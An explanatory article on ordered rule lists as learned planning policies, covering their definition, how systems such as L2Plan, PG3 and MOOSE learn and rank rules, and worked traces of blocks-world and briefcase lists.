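# Reading learned planning policies written as ordered rule lists

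## What an ordered rule list is, and how it controls a planner's actions

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can find actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Most planners search by trying out sequences of actions in a model of the world until one reaches the goal. A program can also learn from practice problems what to do in each situation, and then act without searching. It can store what it learned as an ordered rule list, which is a sequence of if-then rules. At every step, the program checks the rules from the top and takes the action of the first one whose condition holds.

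Such lists can be very short. *PG3* (Yang, Silver and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for learning them, contains one list for each of six kinds of planning problem, and none has more than five rules. A person can read five rules line by line, which is hardly possible with the weights of a neural network. Working out from the rules how the program will behave is harder, and depends first on exactly how the program runs the list.

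### Domains, states and plans

The usual example is the blocks world, where cubes of equal size are stacked in towers on a table and the task is to rearrange them. The table has room for all the cubes, and each cube can carry one other. A *planning domain* describes the facts that can hold in such a world and the actions that can change them, but doesn't specify which objects exist. Levine and Humphreys (2003), in *Learning Action Strategies for Planning Domains using Genetic Programming*, wrote the blocks world in the field's standard notation with three predicates: clear(x), meaning that nothing is on x; on-table(x); and on(x, y). A predicate becomes a fact, such as on(C, B), when actual blocks replace its variables. A *state* is the set of facts true at one moment, and any fact not in the set counts as false.

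An *action schema* is a template for actions, again with variables. It gives the facts that must hold beforehand (the preconditions) and the facts that the action adds and deletes. Levine and Humphreys' version has three:

| Action schema | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| move-block-to-table(x, y) | clear(x), on(x, y) | on-table(x), clear(y) | on(x, y) |
| move-table-to-block(x, z) | clear(x), clear(z), on-table(x) | on(x, z) | on-table(x), clear(z) |
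| move-block-to-block(x, y, z) | clear(x), clear(z), on(x, y) | on(x, z), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(z) |

Applying an action *a* in state *s* removes the facts in del(*a*) and then adds those in add(*a*), which gives the new state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). For example, moving C from B to the table deletes on(C, B) and adds on-table(C) and clear(B). All other facts stay the same.

A planning problem supplies the objects, an initial state and a *goal*. The goal is also a set of facts, and a state satisfies it if it contains all of them, even if it contains others. A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions, each possible in the state where it is taken, that ends in a state satisfying the goal. For example, suppose there are four blocks, with C on B, D on A, and A and B on the table. The goal is to have C and D on the table, B on C, and A on B. One plan is to put C on the table, then D on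 the table, then B on C, and then A on B. No plan is shorter, because every block has to move.

### From a plan to a generalised policy

That plan is good for one problem. If D had started on top of C, the plan's first move would have been impossible. In *Learning Generalized Policies from Planning Examples Using Concept Languages*, Martín and Geffner (2004) describe the remedy in stages, as a function that takes more of the problem as input at each stage. An ordinary policy assigns an action to each state, so it covers every starting point for a fixed goal. A policy that also takes the goal as input covers every goal. A *generalised policy* also works for any set of objects, and so for every problem in the domain.

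Yang and colleagues write such a policy as π(*S*, *G*) = *a*, where *S* is the state, *G* the goal and *a* the next action. They want it to be reactive, meaning that the program finds each action with very little computation and no planning. The policy solves a problem if taking the action π gives in each state leads to the goal. In one of their domains, a ferry carries cars between locations. They learned a policy from problems with three to five cars, and it solved all the test problems, which had ten to twenty cars.

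A good generalised policy can be easy to state even where the best plans are hard to find. Khardon (1999), in *Learning to Take Actions*, notes that finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Martín and Geffner nevertheless give a two-line policy. It first puts all blocks on the table, then moves a block onto its target whenever both are clear and the target is *well placed*, meaning that the target and everything beneath it are already in their goal positions. Its plans are never more than twice as long as the shortest ones.

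*Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) draws the same contrast in terms from control engineering. A classical plan is typically an open-loop sequence of actions, while the solution to a generalised problem is a closed-loop policy that checks the current state and goals before each action. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) treats a policy as a set of permitted steps from state to state, which can leave the program more than one step to choose from.

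### The definition

An ordered rule list determines which action a planner takes. Yang and colleagues call it a lifted decision list, "lifted" because the rules contain variables where a plan would have objects. Their definition has four parts.

1. A *rule* ρ consists of a tuple of variables, a set of state conditions PRE(ρ), a set of goal conditions GOAL(ρ) and an action ACT(ρ) from the domain. Each condition is a predicate, or the negation of one, over the rule's variables.
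2. A *binding* is a choice of actual objects (*o*₁, …, *o*ₖ) for the variables. The rule is applicable if at least one binding makes PRE(ρ) ⊆ *S* and GOAL(ρ) ⊆ *G* true. A negated condition holds when the fact in question is absent.
3. If several bindings qualify, the program uses the first one in some fixed order of object tuples, for example alphabetical order. The rule's action with those objects filled in is the action to take.
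4. An *ordered rule list* is a sequence [ρ₁, …, ρₗ]. The first applicable rule decides the action. If none is applicable, the policy is undefined in that state and gives no action.

Without the third part, the list would not determine an action. Khardon points out that a priority among rules determines which rule acts, but if that rule fits both block C and block D, something else has to determine which block moves. Alphabetical order can decide this, but the names of the blocks are arbitrary, so renaming them can change what the program does, and nothing in the printed rules indicates this.

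Checking bindings also takes much of the computing time. With *n* objects, a rule with *k* variables has *n*ᵏ bindings to check, so twenty blocks and three variables give 8,000. Khardon therefore sets a fixed limit on the number of variables in a rule.

In GOAL(ρ) ⊆ *G*, *G* is the goal as the problem states it, including any parts already achieved. A rule for moving a car to its destination would therefore keep matching after the car had arrived. To prevent this, the ferry list of Yang and colleagues contains conditions of the form "the car is not at x" next to the goal condition "the car is at x". In *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) instead define the goal conditions of their planner, MOOSE, to match only goal facts that do not yet hold.

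### A run by hand

Martín and Geffner's two-line strategy fits into a toy list of two rules:

```
dismantle:  if on(x, y), clear(x), not well-placed(x)
            then move-block-to-table(x, y)

build:      if on-table(x), clear(x), clear(y), well-placed(y),
            and the goal contains on(x, y)
            then move-table-to-block(x, y)
```

The predicate well-placed is a *support predicate*, a property that a person adds to the domain's own three predicates. The program recomputes at each step which blocks have it. The condition "not well-placed(x)" enforces the order that the word "then" expresses in the English version of the strategy. The program keeps no record of having finished dismantling, so without that condition it would take every new tower apart as soon as it had stacked two blocks.

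Here is the list on the four-block problem from above. A dash marks a rule that the program never gets to.

| Step | State before the step | dismantle | build | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | C on B, D on A; A and B on the table | applies to (C, B) and to (D, A); (C, B) comes first | – | C to the table |
| 2 | D on A; A, B and C on the table | applies to (D, A) | – | D to the table |
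| 3 | all four on the table | fails: no block is on another | fails for (A, B), because B is not well placed; applies to (B, C) | B onto C |
| 4 | B on C; A, C and D on the table | fails: B is well placed | applies to (A, B) | A onto B |

After the fourth move the goal holds and the program stops. In step 2, build's printed condition also held for (B, C), since C was by then clear and well placed. The program moved D instead because it tries build only when dismantle has no binding, so build's printed condition is not enough by itself for the rule to apply.

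Other runs never reach the goal. The program may reach a state where no rule applies, or it may return to a state it has already visited. If it returns to an earlier state, it will loop forever, because the same state and goal always produce the same action. Levine and Humphreys count both outcomes as failures. Yang and colleagues stop a run after a fixed number of steps, 1,000 in all but one of their domains.

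A list can also guide a search instead of dictating each action. Levine and Humphreys tried both uses. In what they call first-action planning, the program takes the first action that the list recommends and never reconsiders, as in the trace above. In their breadth-first version, the program explores every plan that the list allows, shortest first, until one reaches the goal. A hand-written list of four rules solved all 100 test problems, each with twenty blocks, both ways. First-action planning looked at about 30 states per problem but found a shortest plan for only 34 of the problems. The breadth-first version looked at about 197 states per problem and found a shortest plan every time. A solved problem is evidence about the list alone only in first-action planning, because the breadth-first version also relies on search.

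### Where the format comes from

Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced the format for sorting objects into two classes by their true-or-false attributes. A decision list was originally a sequence of pairs, each a test and an output of 0 or 1, and the first test that holds determines the output. Rivest suggested reading it as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first. Khardon (1997), in *Learning Action Strategies for Planning Domains*, applied the idea to planning with a system called L2Act, in which the tests contain variables and the outputs are actions. L2Act learned its rules with a variant of Rivest's procedure. Khardon's later paper also notes that the priority list on which such a strategy is based is equivalent to a teleo-reactive program, a format that Nils Nilsson had proposed for controlling agents. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic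 World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) still uses the form, storing its high-level policy as condition-action rules with priorities.

Rivest's lists always give an answer, because the last test is true of everything. Planning lists usually lack such a last line, and researchers have filled the gap in different ways. Fern, Yoon and Givan (2006), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias*, let the program fall back on the legal action that comes first in a fixed order. Their policies never stop for want of a rule, but they can take actions that no line of the list recommends. The choice of binding varies too:

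| System | Several bindings fit | No rule applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Martín and Geffner | picks a fitting object at random | the policy fails |
| Fern and colleagues | takes the first legal action in a fixed order | takes the first legal action in the same order |
| Yang and colleagues | takes the first binding in a fixed order | gives no action, and the run fails |
| Chen and colleagues | takes any fitting binding | the run fails |

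Rule lists differ in whether they include an action's preconditions. Yang and colleagues write them into each rule. Levine and Humphreys leave them out, as do Fern and colleagues, and the program checks them separately. To read these shorter rules correctly, the reader has to know the action schema. For example, a rule that seems to permit moving any misplaced block to the table covers only blocks that are clear and on top of another block.

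### What a rule list is not

Unlike the order of steps in a plan, the order of rules in a list sets only their priority, so the bottom rule may act first. A decision tree can apply further tests whether a test holds or fails, while in a list a test that holds leads straight to the output. Rivest proved that lists with at most *k* conditions per test can express every function that trees of depth *k* can, and others besides. When several rules in an unordered set apply at once, another mechanism has to choose among them, such as the changing "strengths" in some of the older rule-based programs that Khardon discusses. MOOSE, by Chen and colleagues, only partly orders its rules. It ranks each rule by the number of actions that remained to the goal in the plan it came from, but many rules can share a rank, and it breaks ties arbitrarily.

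## How the rules and their order are learned

A program that learns an ordered rule list has to find good rules and put them in order. It usually learns from small problems that a search planner can solve, and the finished list must then work on larger ones. Learners differ in when and why they give a rule its position, so a reader can't tell from the list alone whether the top rule is there because it was right most often in training or because it handles an exception.

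### Covering the examples rule by rule

Khardon's L2Act learns from solved problems. Galea, Levine and colleagues (2007), in *Optimisation of Generalised Policies via Evolutionary Computation*, describe how. Each state in a solution, paired with the action that the solution takes there, is one example. The program then repeats three steps:

1. It writes out every possible rule for every action, within set limits on the number of conditions and variables.
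2. It scores these rules on the examples that remain and picks the best one.
3. It adds that rule to the bottom of the list and removes the examples that the rule covers.

The loop ends when no examples remain, and a rule's position in the list is the round in which the program picked it. One such rule makes the robot put down the block it is holding if the block that should go underneath isn't clear. The limits in the first step keep the work manageable. In *Learning to Take Actions*, Khardon shows that learning time grows exponentially with the number of variables in a rule, but only polynomially with the number of predicates and objects.

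Rivest's original procedure adds a test to the list only if all the remaining examples that pass it belong to the same class. It can therefore add a general test only after earlier tests have removed the exceptions.

Plans make less tidy examples, because several actions may be equally good in a state and a plan records only one of them. This can affect the order in which rules are learned. The four-block run from earlier gives four examples: C to the table, D to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. Suppose the only candidates are the two toy rules, dismantle and build, and the learner prefers rules that are right wherever they apply and, among those, the rule that covers the most examples. Dismantle applies in the first two states and gives the recorded action both times. Build applies in the last three states, but in the first of these it moves B onto C, where the plan moved D to the table.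 Dismantle therefore goes first. With its two examples removed, build is right on both of the others, and the list is complete.

Moving B onto C at that point would have led to a plan just as short. Martín and Geffner, who used the same covering method, counted every action that begins a shortest plan as correct. If the learner labels the four states that way, build is correct in all three of its states. Build then goes first because it covers three examples to dismantle's two, and dismantle handles the remaining one. Both lists solve the problem in four moves, and their order differs only because the examples were recorded differently.

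Galea and colleagues object more generally that covering is likely to put the rules for the most frequent actions at the top of the list, although an efficient plan often needs a rarer action first. This is because the usual measure of a good rule depends on how many examples it covers, and a few frequent actions tend to dominate the examples.

L2Act's lists did only moderately well on larger problems. According to Galea and colleagues, Khardon trained blocks-world lists on solutions to eight-block problems, and the lists solved 83% of new problems with seven blocks and 56% of those with twenty. Levine and Humphreys cite an earlier paper by Khardon that gives about 80% with eight blocks and 60% with twenty. In the logistics domain, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, lists trained on two-package problems solved 80% of test problems with two packages and 68% of those with thirty.

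Each round of the loop removes at least one example, so a list can't have more rules than there are examples. Nothing else in the loop limits its length, but there is a theoretical reason to prefer a short list. Khardon proved that if a learner finds a sufficiently concise strategy that agrees with every example in a large enough set, then with high probability the strategy will succeed almost as often as the teacher who supplied the examples. The proof has to account for the learner's own actions determining which states it meets next, which doesn't happen when sorting objects. It also assumes that new problems come from the same source as the practice problems, so it doesn't cover the step from eight blocks to twenty.

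### Breeding whole lists

In L2Plan, the system of Levine and Humphreys, a rule's position can change throughout learning. L2Plan uses genetic programming, a method that keeps a population of candidate programs and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones at random. Each candidate is a complete rule list. The population has 100 candidates, and each starts as a random list of one to four rules. Some of these rules may contradict themselves.

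To compare lists, L2Plan needs to know how bad each wrong action is. It takes a practice problem, goes through the states along a shortest plan, and tries every possible action in each. An action that begins a shortest plan costs 0, and any other action costs the number of extra steps it leads to. In the blocks world the cost is at most 2, since one further move can undo any mistake. Thirty problems with five blocks each gave 135 examples. The fitness of a list π is

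F(π) = 1 / (1 + average cost of π's actions over the examples).

A list that picks a lowest-cost action in each of the 135 states has a fitness of 1. A single mistake of cost 2 lowers the fitness to about 0.985. Evolution stops as soon as a list reaches 1.

To make new lists, the program cuts two lists and joins the pieces, exchanges single rules between them, or mixes the conditions of two rules that have the same action. It also makes random changes to single lists: it swaps the positions of two rules (the rule swap), inserts a new rule at a random position, deletes a rule or changes its conditions. A good order survives because it leads to lower-cost actions. But if two orders give the same results in every training state, they have the same fitness, and the list keeps whichever one arose by chance.

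A rule's conditions can also adapt to its position in the list. Before a list joins the population, L2Plan tries ten random changes to its conditions, keeps the best one if it raises the list's fitness, and repeats this up to ten times, without reordering the rules. A condition that is too broad can remain if the rules above it handle the cases where it would do harm.

The blocks-world list that Levine and Humphreys print has six rules, against four in the list they wrote by hand. Fitness takes no account of length, so L2Plan has no reason to remove a rule that does nothing. The learned list solved all 400 test problems, 100 of each size:

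| Blocks | Shortest plans, first-action planning | Average extra steps, first-action planning | Shortest plans, breadth-first search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 | 0.00 | 100 |
| 10 | 86 | 0.15 | 94 |
| 15 | 65 | 0.57 | 88 |
| 20 | 46 | 0.91 | 84 |

Evolution continued until the list made no mistakes on five-block examples, so its perfect score at that size is expected. No larger problem influenced the rules or their order, but the plans with twenty blocks still averaged less than one unnecessary step, and the learned list found more shortest plans than the hand-written one did in first-action planning.

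Levine and Humphreys also tried the briefcase domain, where a briefcase carries objects between cities. Training on 167 examples produced a list of five rules, which again solved all 400 test problems. On 100 problems with four objects and ten cities, it found a shortest plan for 76. The hand-written list, which lacked one of the five rules but was otherwise the same, found a shortest plan for 74.

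A published rule list may be the best of several attempts. Galea and colleagues ran a later version of L2Plan on the briefcase domain 15 times, each time with 30 new random training problems. Only three of the 15 resulting lists solved every test problem, and the researchers chose one of those three to publish.

They tested their objection to covering by comparing that list with a briefcase list that Fern and colleagues had learned by a covering method. The other list moves the briefcase before taking out the objects that have already arrived. Both lists solved all 400 problems, but L2Plan's found a shortest plan more often and wasted fewer steps on the rest. Galea and colleagues attributed this to rule order. The evidence is modest, since they had selected their own list from several runs. They also had to simplify one of the other list's rules and swap it with the next rule before L2Plan's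 format could express it. When they removed the briefcase's own destination from the problems, L2Plan's list still solved all 400 and the other solved 31. The other list failed because two of its rules move the briefcase only if it is at its own destination, not because of rule order.

A later version, *L2Plan2* (Galea and Levine, 2008), uses the general-purpose planner FF to choose an action whenever the list gives no action or starts to loop, and then returns to the list. FF also supplies the training plans, which are not always the shortest, so a cost of 0 no longer guarantees that an action was the best available.

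### Repairing a list where it fails

The PG3 method of Yang and colleagues starts with an empty list and searches through edited versions of it. An edit can add or delete a rule, add or delete a condition, or build a new rule from a plan. PG3 scores the edited lists and generally continues from the best so far, for 2,500 rounds in the experiments. It postpones lists that choose the same actions as earlier ones in a sample of states, so it spends little time on reorderings that don't change the actions chosen in those states.

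The score has to reward lists that are nearly right. The number of problems a list solves is a poor score, since a list that lacks one rule may solve none. Comparing the list with a planner's plans can also be misleading. In the Forest domain, for example, an agent can walk along a marked trail or across open ground, and has to climb over any rocks in its way. A list that follows the trail and climbs the rocks always succeeds, but many of the planner's plans leave the trail, so the list appears to be wrong at most of the steps.

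PG3 instead gives the planner the list as a guide. At each state, the planner can take an ordinary action, which counts as 1 in its search, or follow the list for up to 50 steps, which counts as 0. PG3 then scores the list by counting the actions in the finished plan that differ from the list's choice. Lower scores are better, and the final score is the worst one from any training problem. If a Forest list follows the trail but doesn't include climbing, the planner follows it to the first rock, adds the climb and goes back to following the list. Each rock on the way adds 1 to the score.

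Yang and colleagues proved an upper bound on this score for a simpler kind of policy, a table with one entry for each state and goal. For such a table, the score is never higher than the number of entries that have to change before the policy solves every problem. The proof doesn't apply to rule lists, where one edit can change the action in many states.

The edit that builds a rule from a plan is the one most closely related to the rules' order. It finds the last action in the plan that differs from the one the rule list would choose. It then follows the plan from that action to the next goal fact that becomes true and stays true to the end, and finds the conditions those steps needed to succeed. It tries to build the rule from only some of these conditions, adds more if the rule doesn't yet produce the right action, and replaces the specific objects with variables.

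One of Yang and colleagues' examples starts with a ferry list whose only rule is to unload a car at its destination. The plan's last two actions are sailing from location 2 to location 8 with a car aboard and unloading it there. The sailing is the last action that the list gets wrong, so PG3 writes a second rule: if a car is aboard and the ferry is not at the car's destination, sail there.

When PG3 builds a new rule from a plan, it inserts the rule directly above the first rule that applied in the state where the list went wrong. If the new rule went lower, the old one would still take effect in that state. A rule may therefore have been added to correct the one below it. If no rule applied in that state, the new rule goes to the bottom, as in the ferry example. PG3 can also add a rule without using a plan, and it then tries every possible position. Yang and colleagues relied on this method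 in Forest, because rules built from plans led to long lists there that fitted the training problems too closely.

A small penalty keeps the lists short. PG3 charges 0.00001 for every condition in a list, which is only enough to decide between lists whose scores are otherwise equal. Yang and colleagues trained ten lists per domain, each on its own random problems, and tested each on 30 further problems, most of them larger. In the table, the last three columns give the average share of test problems solved:

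| Domain | Rules in the printed list | Objects in training | Objects in testing | PG3 | Lists scored against a planner's plans | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery | 3 | 9–17 | 70–110 | 100% | 10% | 40% |
| Forest | 2 | 64–100 | 100–144 | 100% | 16% | 13% |
| Gripper | 4 | 20–30 | 60–80 | 100% | 20% | 6% |
| Miconic | 5 | 6–30 | 11–150 | 100% | 10% | 12% |
| Ferry | 4 | 13–20 | 30–50 | 100% | 90% | 11% |
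| Spanner | 3 | 9–15 | 30–60 | 100% | 56% | 37% |

All 60 of PG3's rule lists solved all of their test problems. A small graph neural network, which passes information between related objects and was trained to imitate a planner's plans, did much worse. But when Yang and colleagues scored rule lists against a planner's plans, the lists also did badly in most domains, and in Delivery and Miconic they did worse than the network. Much of PG3's advantage therefore seems to come from how it scores rule lists, so the gap isn't good evidence that rule lists generalise better than neural networks.

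PG3 was also quick in most domains. On average, it found a good list in less than two seconds for Delivery and in about seven minutes for Miconic, its slowest domain.

### Ranking rules by distance to the goal

MOOSE, the planner of Chen and colleagues, doesn't search through lists at all. It calculates its rules backwards from the goal, using *goal regression*. This means working out what must hold before an action so that the goal holds after it. Suppose *g* is a set of facts, and an action *a* adds at least one of them and deletes none. Then

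regr(*g*, *a*) = (*g* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*).

In words, MOOSE removes the facts that the action will bring about and puts in the action's preconditions.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to bring a cake from the backyard to the kitchen. The robot starts in the kitchen, and so does a dog. The shortest plan is to move to the backyard, pick up the cake, move back and put the cake down. MOOSE begins with the goal, which is for the cake to be in the kitchen, and regresses it over the last action. Putting the cake down adds the goal fact and requires the robot to be in the kitchen with the cake in its hand, so these two facts replace the goal. MOOSE then regresses them over the move before that, and so on back to the start. At every step it saves a rule, with variables in place of the objects. Each of the four rules below has the goal condition that object x should be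 at place y:

| Steps left | What must hold | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | it is at y and holds x | puts x down |
| 2 | it is at z and holds x | moves to y, puts x down |
| 3 | it is at z, x is at z, and its hand is free | picks up x, moves to y, puts x down |
| 4 | it is at y, x is at z, and its hand is free | moves to z, picks up x, moves to y, puts x down |

The dog doesn't appear in any rule, because none of the actions depends on it. Each rule contains all the remaining actions, so the robot can carry out several steps before the program checks the rules again.

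The program tries the rules in order of rank, starting with those that have the fewest steps left, so a robot holding an object at its destination will put it down before doing anything else.

The fourth rule uses y for both the robot's starting place and the object's destination because both were the kitchen in the training problem. If the robot starts in a third room with its hand free and the cake is in the backyard, none of the four rules applies. MOOSE needs another training problem to cover that case, and each such case increases the number of rules.

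When a problem has several goal facts, MOOSE takes them one at a time. It finds a shortest plan for the first, saves the rules derived from that plan, and continues from the resulting state to the next goal. By default, it tries up to three goal orders for each problem.

MOOSE scaled much further than the earlier systems. Chen and colleagues trained it five times on each of eight domains and tested it on 90 problems per domain. On average it solved 719.6 of the 720 problems, while LAMA, a leading search planner, solved 558. It also solved all 360 problems in four domains with numerical quantities. In the Ferry domain, the training problems had at most two cars and the test problems had up to 974. The domains favour this kind of method, though, because Chen and colleagues picked ones where some plan is easy to find but a shortest plan is hard, and they removed the path-finding from two of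 them.

Some of the resulting rule sets are far too long for a person to read as a whole. Chen and colleagues also tried a version that regresses two goal facts together, which usually gives shorter plans but needs many more rules:

| Domain | Rules, one goal at a time | Rules, up to two goals together | Plan length with two goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper | 4 | 10 | 25.0% shorter |
| Ferry | 5 | 37 | 9.7% shorter |
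| Transport | 5 | 82 | 7.4% shorter |
| Miconic | 11 | 62 | 2.1% shorter |
| Satellite | 13 | 252 | 17.5% shorter |
| Rovers | 88 | 2,450 | 6.2% shorter |
| Logistics | 90 | 980 | 1.1% shorter |
| Barman | 167 | 224 | 2.0% longer |

With three goals together, the Rovers set grows to 8,481 rules. Even with one goal at a time, three of the eight domains had 88 or more rules. A person could check any one of those rules, but would struggle to track which others might apply first.

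The ranks also don't fully determine what MOOSE does. To save time, the program first tries the rule it used last, and goes through the rest in order only if that one no longer applies. So it can use the same rule several times in a row even when a rule with a better rank also applies. Someone who traces a run by rank alone may predict the wrong action.

### What a reader can infer from the order

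Two learners can produce the same order for different reasons. In the ferry list that Yang and colleagues print from PG3, the first rule unloads a car that has reached its destination. The rules below it are for sailing with a car aboard, loading a car, and sailing to a waiting car. These four rules apply when one, two, three and four steps remain before a car is delivered, so ranking them by distance to the goal would give the same order. PG3 doesn't calculate that distance, but it always repairs the last mistake in a plan, so it tends to write the rule for the final step first and add rules for earlier steps underneath. In another PG3 list, a rule may be at the top because the rule below it once gave the wrong action, so higher rules aren't always closer to the goal.

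When a covering method learns a rule list, a rule's position is a clue to how much evidence supports it. The program chooses the first rule using all the examples, and each later rule using only the examples that remain. The last rule has had the least testing and may rest on a few unusual states, or just one, even if its condition looks as general as any other. MOOSE's ranks don't indicate how much evidence supports a rule, because a rule with one step left may come from a single training plan and a rule with four steps left from many.

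To check whether L2Plan's training examples influenced the order of two rules, a reader can swap the rules and recalculate the fitness. If the fitness drops, the examples favoured the printed order. If it stays the same, nothing in training determined which rule should come first. The order may still matter in a problem with twenty blocks, where states can occur that no five-block example contained.

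## Reading two learned lists line by line

Levine and Humphreys published two rule lists learned by L2Plan, one for the blocks world and one for the briefcase domain. Someone who knows a domain's actions can read its list in a few minutes, so the two lists are good examples of what reading can achieve.

### The blocks-world list

The variable names here are shorter than in the original, but the conditions and their order are the same:

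```
1. if on(x, y), and the goal contains on-table(x)
   then move-block-to-table(x, y)

2. if well-placed(z), not well-placed(x), and the goal contains on(x, z)
   then move-table-to-block(x, z)

3. if well-placed(z), and the goal contains on(x, z)
   then move-block-to-block(x, y, z)

4. if well-placed(y), not well-placed(x)
   then move-block-to-table(x, y)

5. if not on-table(y), not well-placed(x)
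   then move-block-to-table(x, y)

6. if clear(x), not well-placed(x)
   then move-block-to-table(x, y)
```

The program also checks each action's preconditions, so the block that moves and the block it lands on must both be clear. If "misplaced" stands for "not well placed", the rules in plain English are:

1. If a block belongs on the table but is on another block, put it on the table.
2. If a block on the table belongs on a well-placed block, put it there.
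3. If a block on top of another block belongs on a different, well-placed block, put it there.
4. If a misplaced block is on a well-placed one, put it on the table.
5. If a misplaced block is at the top of a tower of three or more, put it on the table.
6. If a misplaced block is on any other block, put it on the table.

Rules 1 to 3 each put a block in its final position. When no block can go straight to its final position, the program uses rules 4 to 6, each of which moves a misplaced block out of the way to the table.

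A five-block problem shows both parts of the strategy. It comes from *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992), with numbers replacing the original letters. Block 1 starts on block 2, and block 3 starts on block 4, which is on block 5. The goal is to have 3 on 2, 2 on 4, and 1 on 5, with 4 and 5 on the table.

| Step | State before the step | Rule | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
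| 1 | 1 on 2; 3 on 4 on 5 | 5 | 3 to the table |
| 2 | 1 on 2; 4 on 5; 3 alone | 1 | 4 to the table |
| 3 | 1 on 2; 3, 4 and 5 alone | 3 | 1 onto 5 |
| 4 | 1 on 5; 2, 3 and 4 alone | 2 | 2 onto 4 |
| 5 | 1 on 5; 2 on 4; 3 alone | 2 | 3 onto 2 |

At the start, only blocks 1 and 3 are clear. Neither belongs on the table, and their targets both have blocks on them, so rules 1 to 3 fail. Rule 4 fails because both blocks are on misplaced blocks. Rule 5 fits block 3 but not block 1, whose tower has only two blocks.

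Gupta and Nau call this kind of situation a *deadlock*. Block 1 is above 2 and has to end up above 5, while 3 is above 5 and has to end up above 2, so neither can move into place until the other moves. Block 3 also forms a deadlock by itself, because it has to end up above 4 again but 4 must move first. Moving 3 to the table resolves both deadlocks. Moving 1 would resolve only the first, and 3 would still have to go to the table later.

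### What the list could do without

The following analysis uses only the printed rules and action schemas to work out which parts of the list matter. Levine and Humphreys do not report this analysis among their results.

Removing three of the conditions would not change the policy's behaviour. In rule 1, on(x, y) repeats a precondition of the action, as does clear(x) in rule 6. The condition "not well-placed(x)" in rule 2 is less obviously redundant, because it follows from two other facts about the block being moved: it is on the table, and it belongs on another block.

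Rules 4 and 5 are special cases of rule 6. All three have the same action, and any pair of blocks that satisfies rule 4 or 5 also satisfies rule 6. Without rules 4 and 5, the program would still find an action in the same states, but it might choose a different misplaced block to move first.

That choice can change the length of the plan. The table gives the number of moves for three goals, each from the starting position above. When a rule fits several blocks, the program moves the lowest-numbered one.

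| Goal (all other blocks on the table) | Printed list | Without rule 4 | Without rules 4 and 5 | Shortest plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 on 2 on 4; 1 on 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 on 3 on 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 on 5 on 2; 1 on 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

For the first goal, rule 5 saves a move by selecting block 3. For the second, rule 4 correctly selects block 1, where rule 5 would have selected block 3. For the third, rule 4 wrongly selects block 1 because block 2 underneath is well placed. Block 3 has to go to the table in any case, and moving it alone would have been enough.

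The printed list makes an unnecessary move on a problem with only five blocks. None of Levine and Humphreys' five-block test problems exposed this mistake, but a reader can find it by asking when rule 4 would pick the wrong block.

### Comparison with the hand-written list

Levine and Humphreys' four hand-written rules do the same as rules 3, 2, 1 and 6 of the learned list, in that order. The learned list therefore differs in the order of the rules that put blocks in their final positions, and in its two extra rules, 4 and 5.

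A result from Gupta and Nau helps show which difference matters. They describe a procedure with the same strategy, which puts a block in its final position if it can and otherwise moves an arbitrary deadlocked block to the table. They proved that only the arbitrary choice can make the plan longer than necessary. The order of the other moves doesn't affect the plan's length, because a block that can go to its final position can still go there after another block has done so.

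Rules 4 and 5 must therefore be the reason the learned list produces shorter plans than the hand-written list in first-action planning. With twenty blocks, the learned list's plans averaged 0.91 extra moves, compared with 1.26 for the hand-written list.

The same two rules explain why the learned list did worse than the hand-written one with breadth-first search. The last rule of the hand-written list allows any misplaced block to move to the table, so the search can try them all. Rule 4 of the learned list allows this move only for blocks that are on well-placed ones. For the third goal above, it allows only block 1 to move, so search within the list cannot find the five-move plan. But the restriction halved the number of states the program examined, to about 99 per problem.

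A reader who recognises the strategy can also work out a limit on plan length that isn't stated in the rules. Suppose *q* of the *m* blocks are already in their final positions. Every plan needs at least *m* − *q* moves, since each of the other blocks has to move. Gupta and Nau proved that their procedure needs at most 2(*m* − *q*), because no block moves more than twice. The same argument works for L2Plan's list. In the problem traced above, only block 5 starts in its final position, so the plan must have between four and eight moves, and it has five.

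Plans are usually much shorter than this limit allows. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiebaux tested several such methods on large problems and found that the plans averaged well under twice the shortest length.

L2Plan's list needs a goal that gives every block's position. If the goal leaves out the bottom block of a tower, that block never counts as well placed, and the program can't build on it. Gupta and Nau show how to fill in the missing positions without lengthening the shortest plan.

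### The briefcase list

In the briefcase domain, *b* is the briefcase, *o* an object, *c* the city where the briefcase is, and *d* a city it could move to:

```
1. if not at(o, c), and the goal contains at(o, c)
   then take-out(o, b, c)

2. if at(b, c), and the goal does not contain at(o, c)
   then put-in(o, b, c)

3. if object(o), at(o, d),
   and the goal contains neither at(o, d) nor at(o, c)
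   then move-briefcase(b, c, d)

4. if object(o), at(o, d), and the goal does not contain at(o, d)
   then move-briefcase(b, c, d)

5. if object(o), in-briefcase(o, b), and the goal contains at(o, d)
   then move-briefcase(b, c, d)
```

In plain English:

1. Take out an object that has reached its destination.
2. Put in an object that is here but belongs elsewhere.
3. Go to a misplaced object, unless it belongs in the city the briefcase is leaving.
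4. Go to any misplaced object.
5. Take an object in the briefcase to its destination.

Before the briefcase leaves a city, the program unloads and loads everything it can there. It then collects all the misplaced objects, dropping some off if their destinations are on the way, and makes delivery-only trips after that. The program uses this strategy because rule 5 is last in the list.

Rule 1 takes an object out of the briefcase in city *c* only if the object is not at *c*. If an object's location changed as the briefcase moved, this rule could never apply, and the list would never deliver anything. Since the list solved every test problem, objects in this version of the domain must lose their location when they go into the briefcase. The "not at *c*" condition is then always true when the action is possible, so it could be removed.

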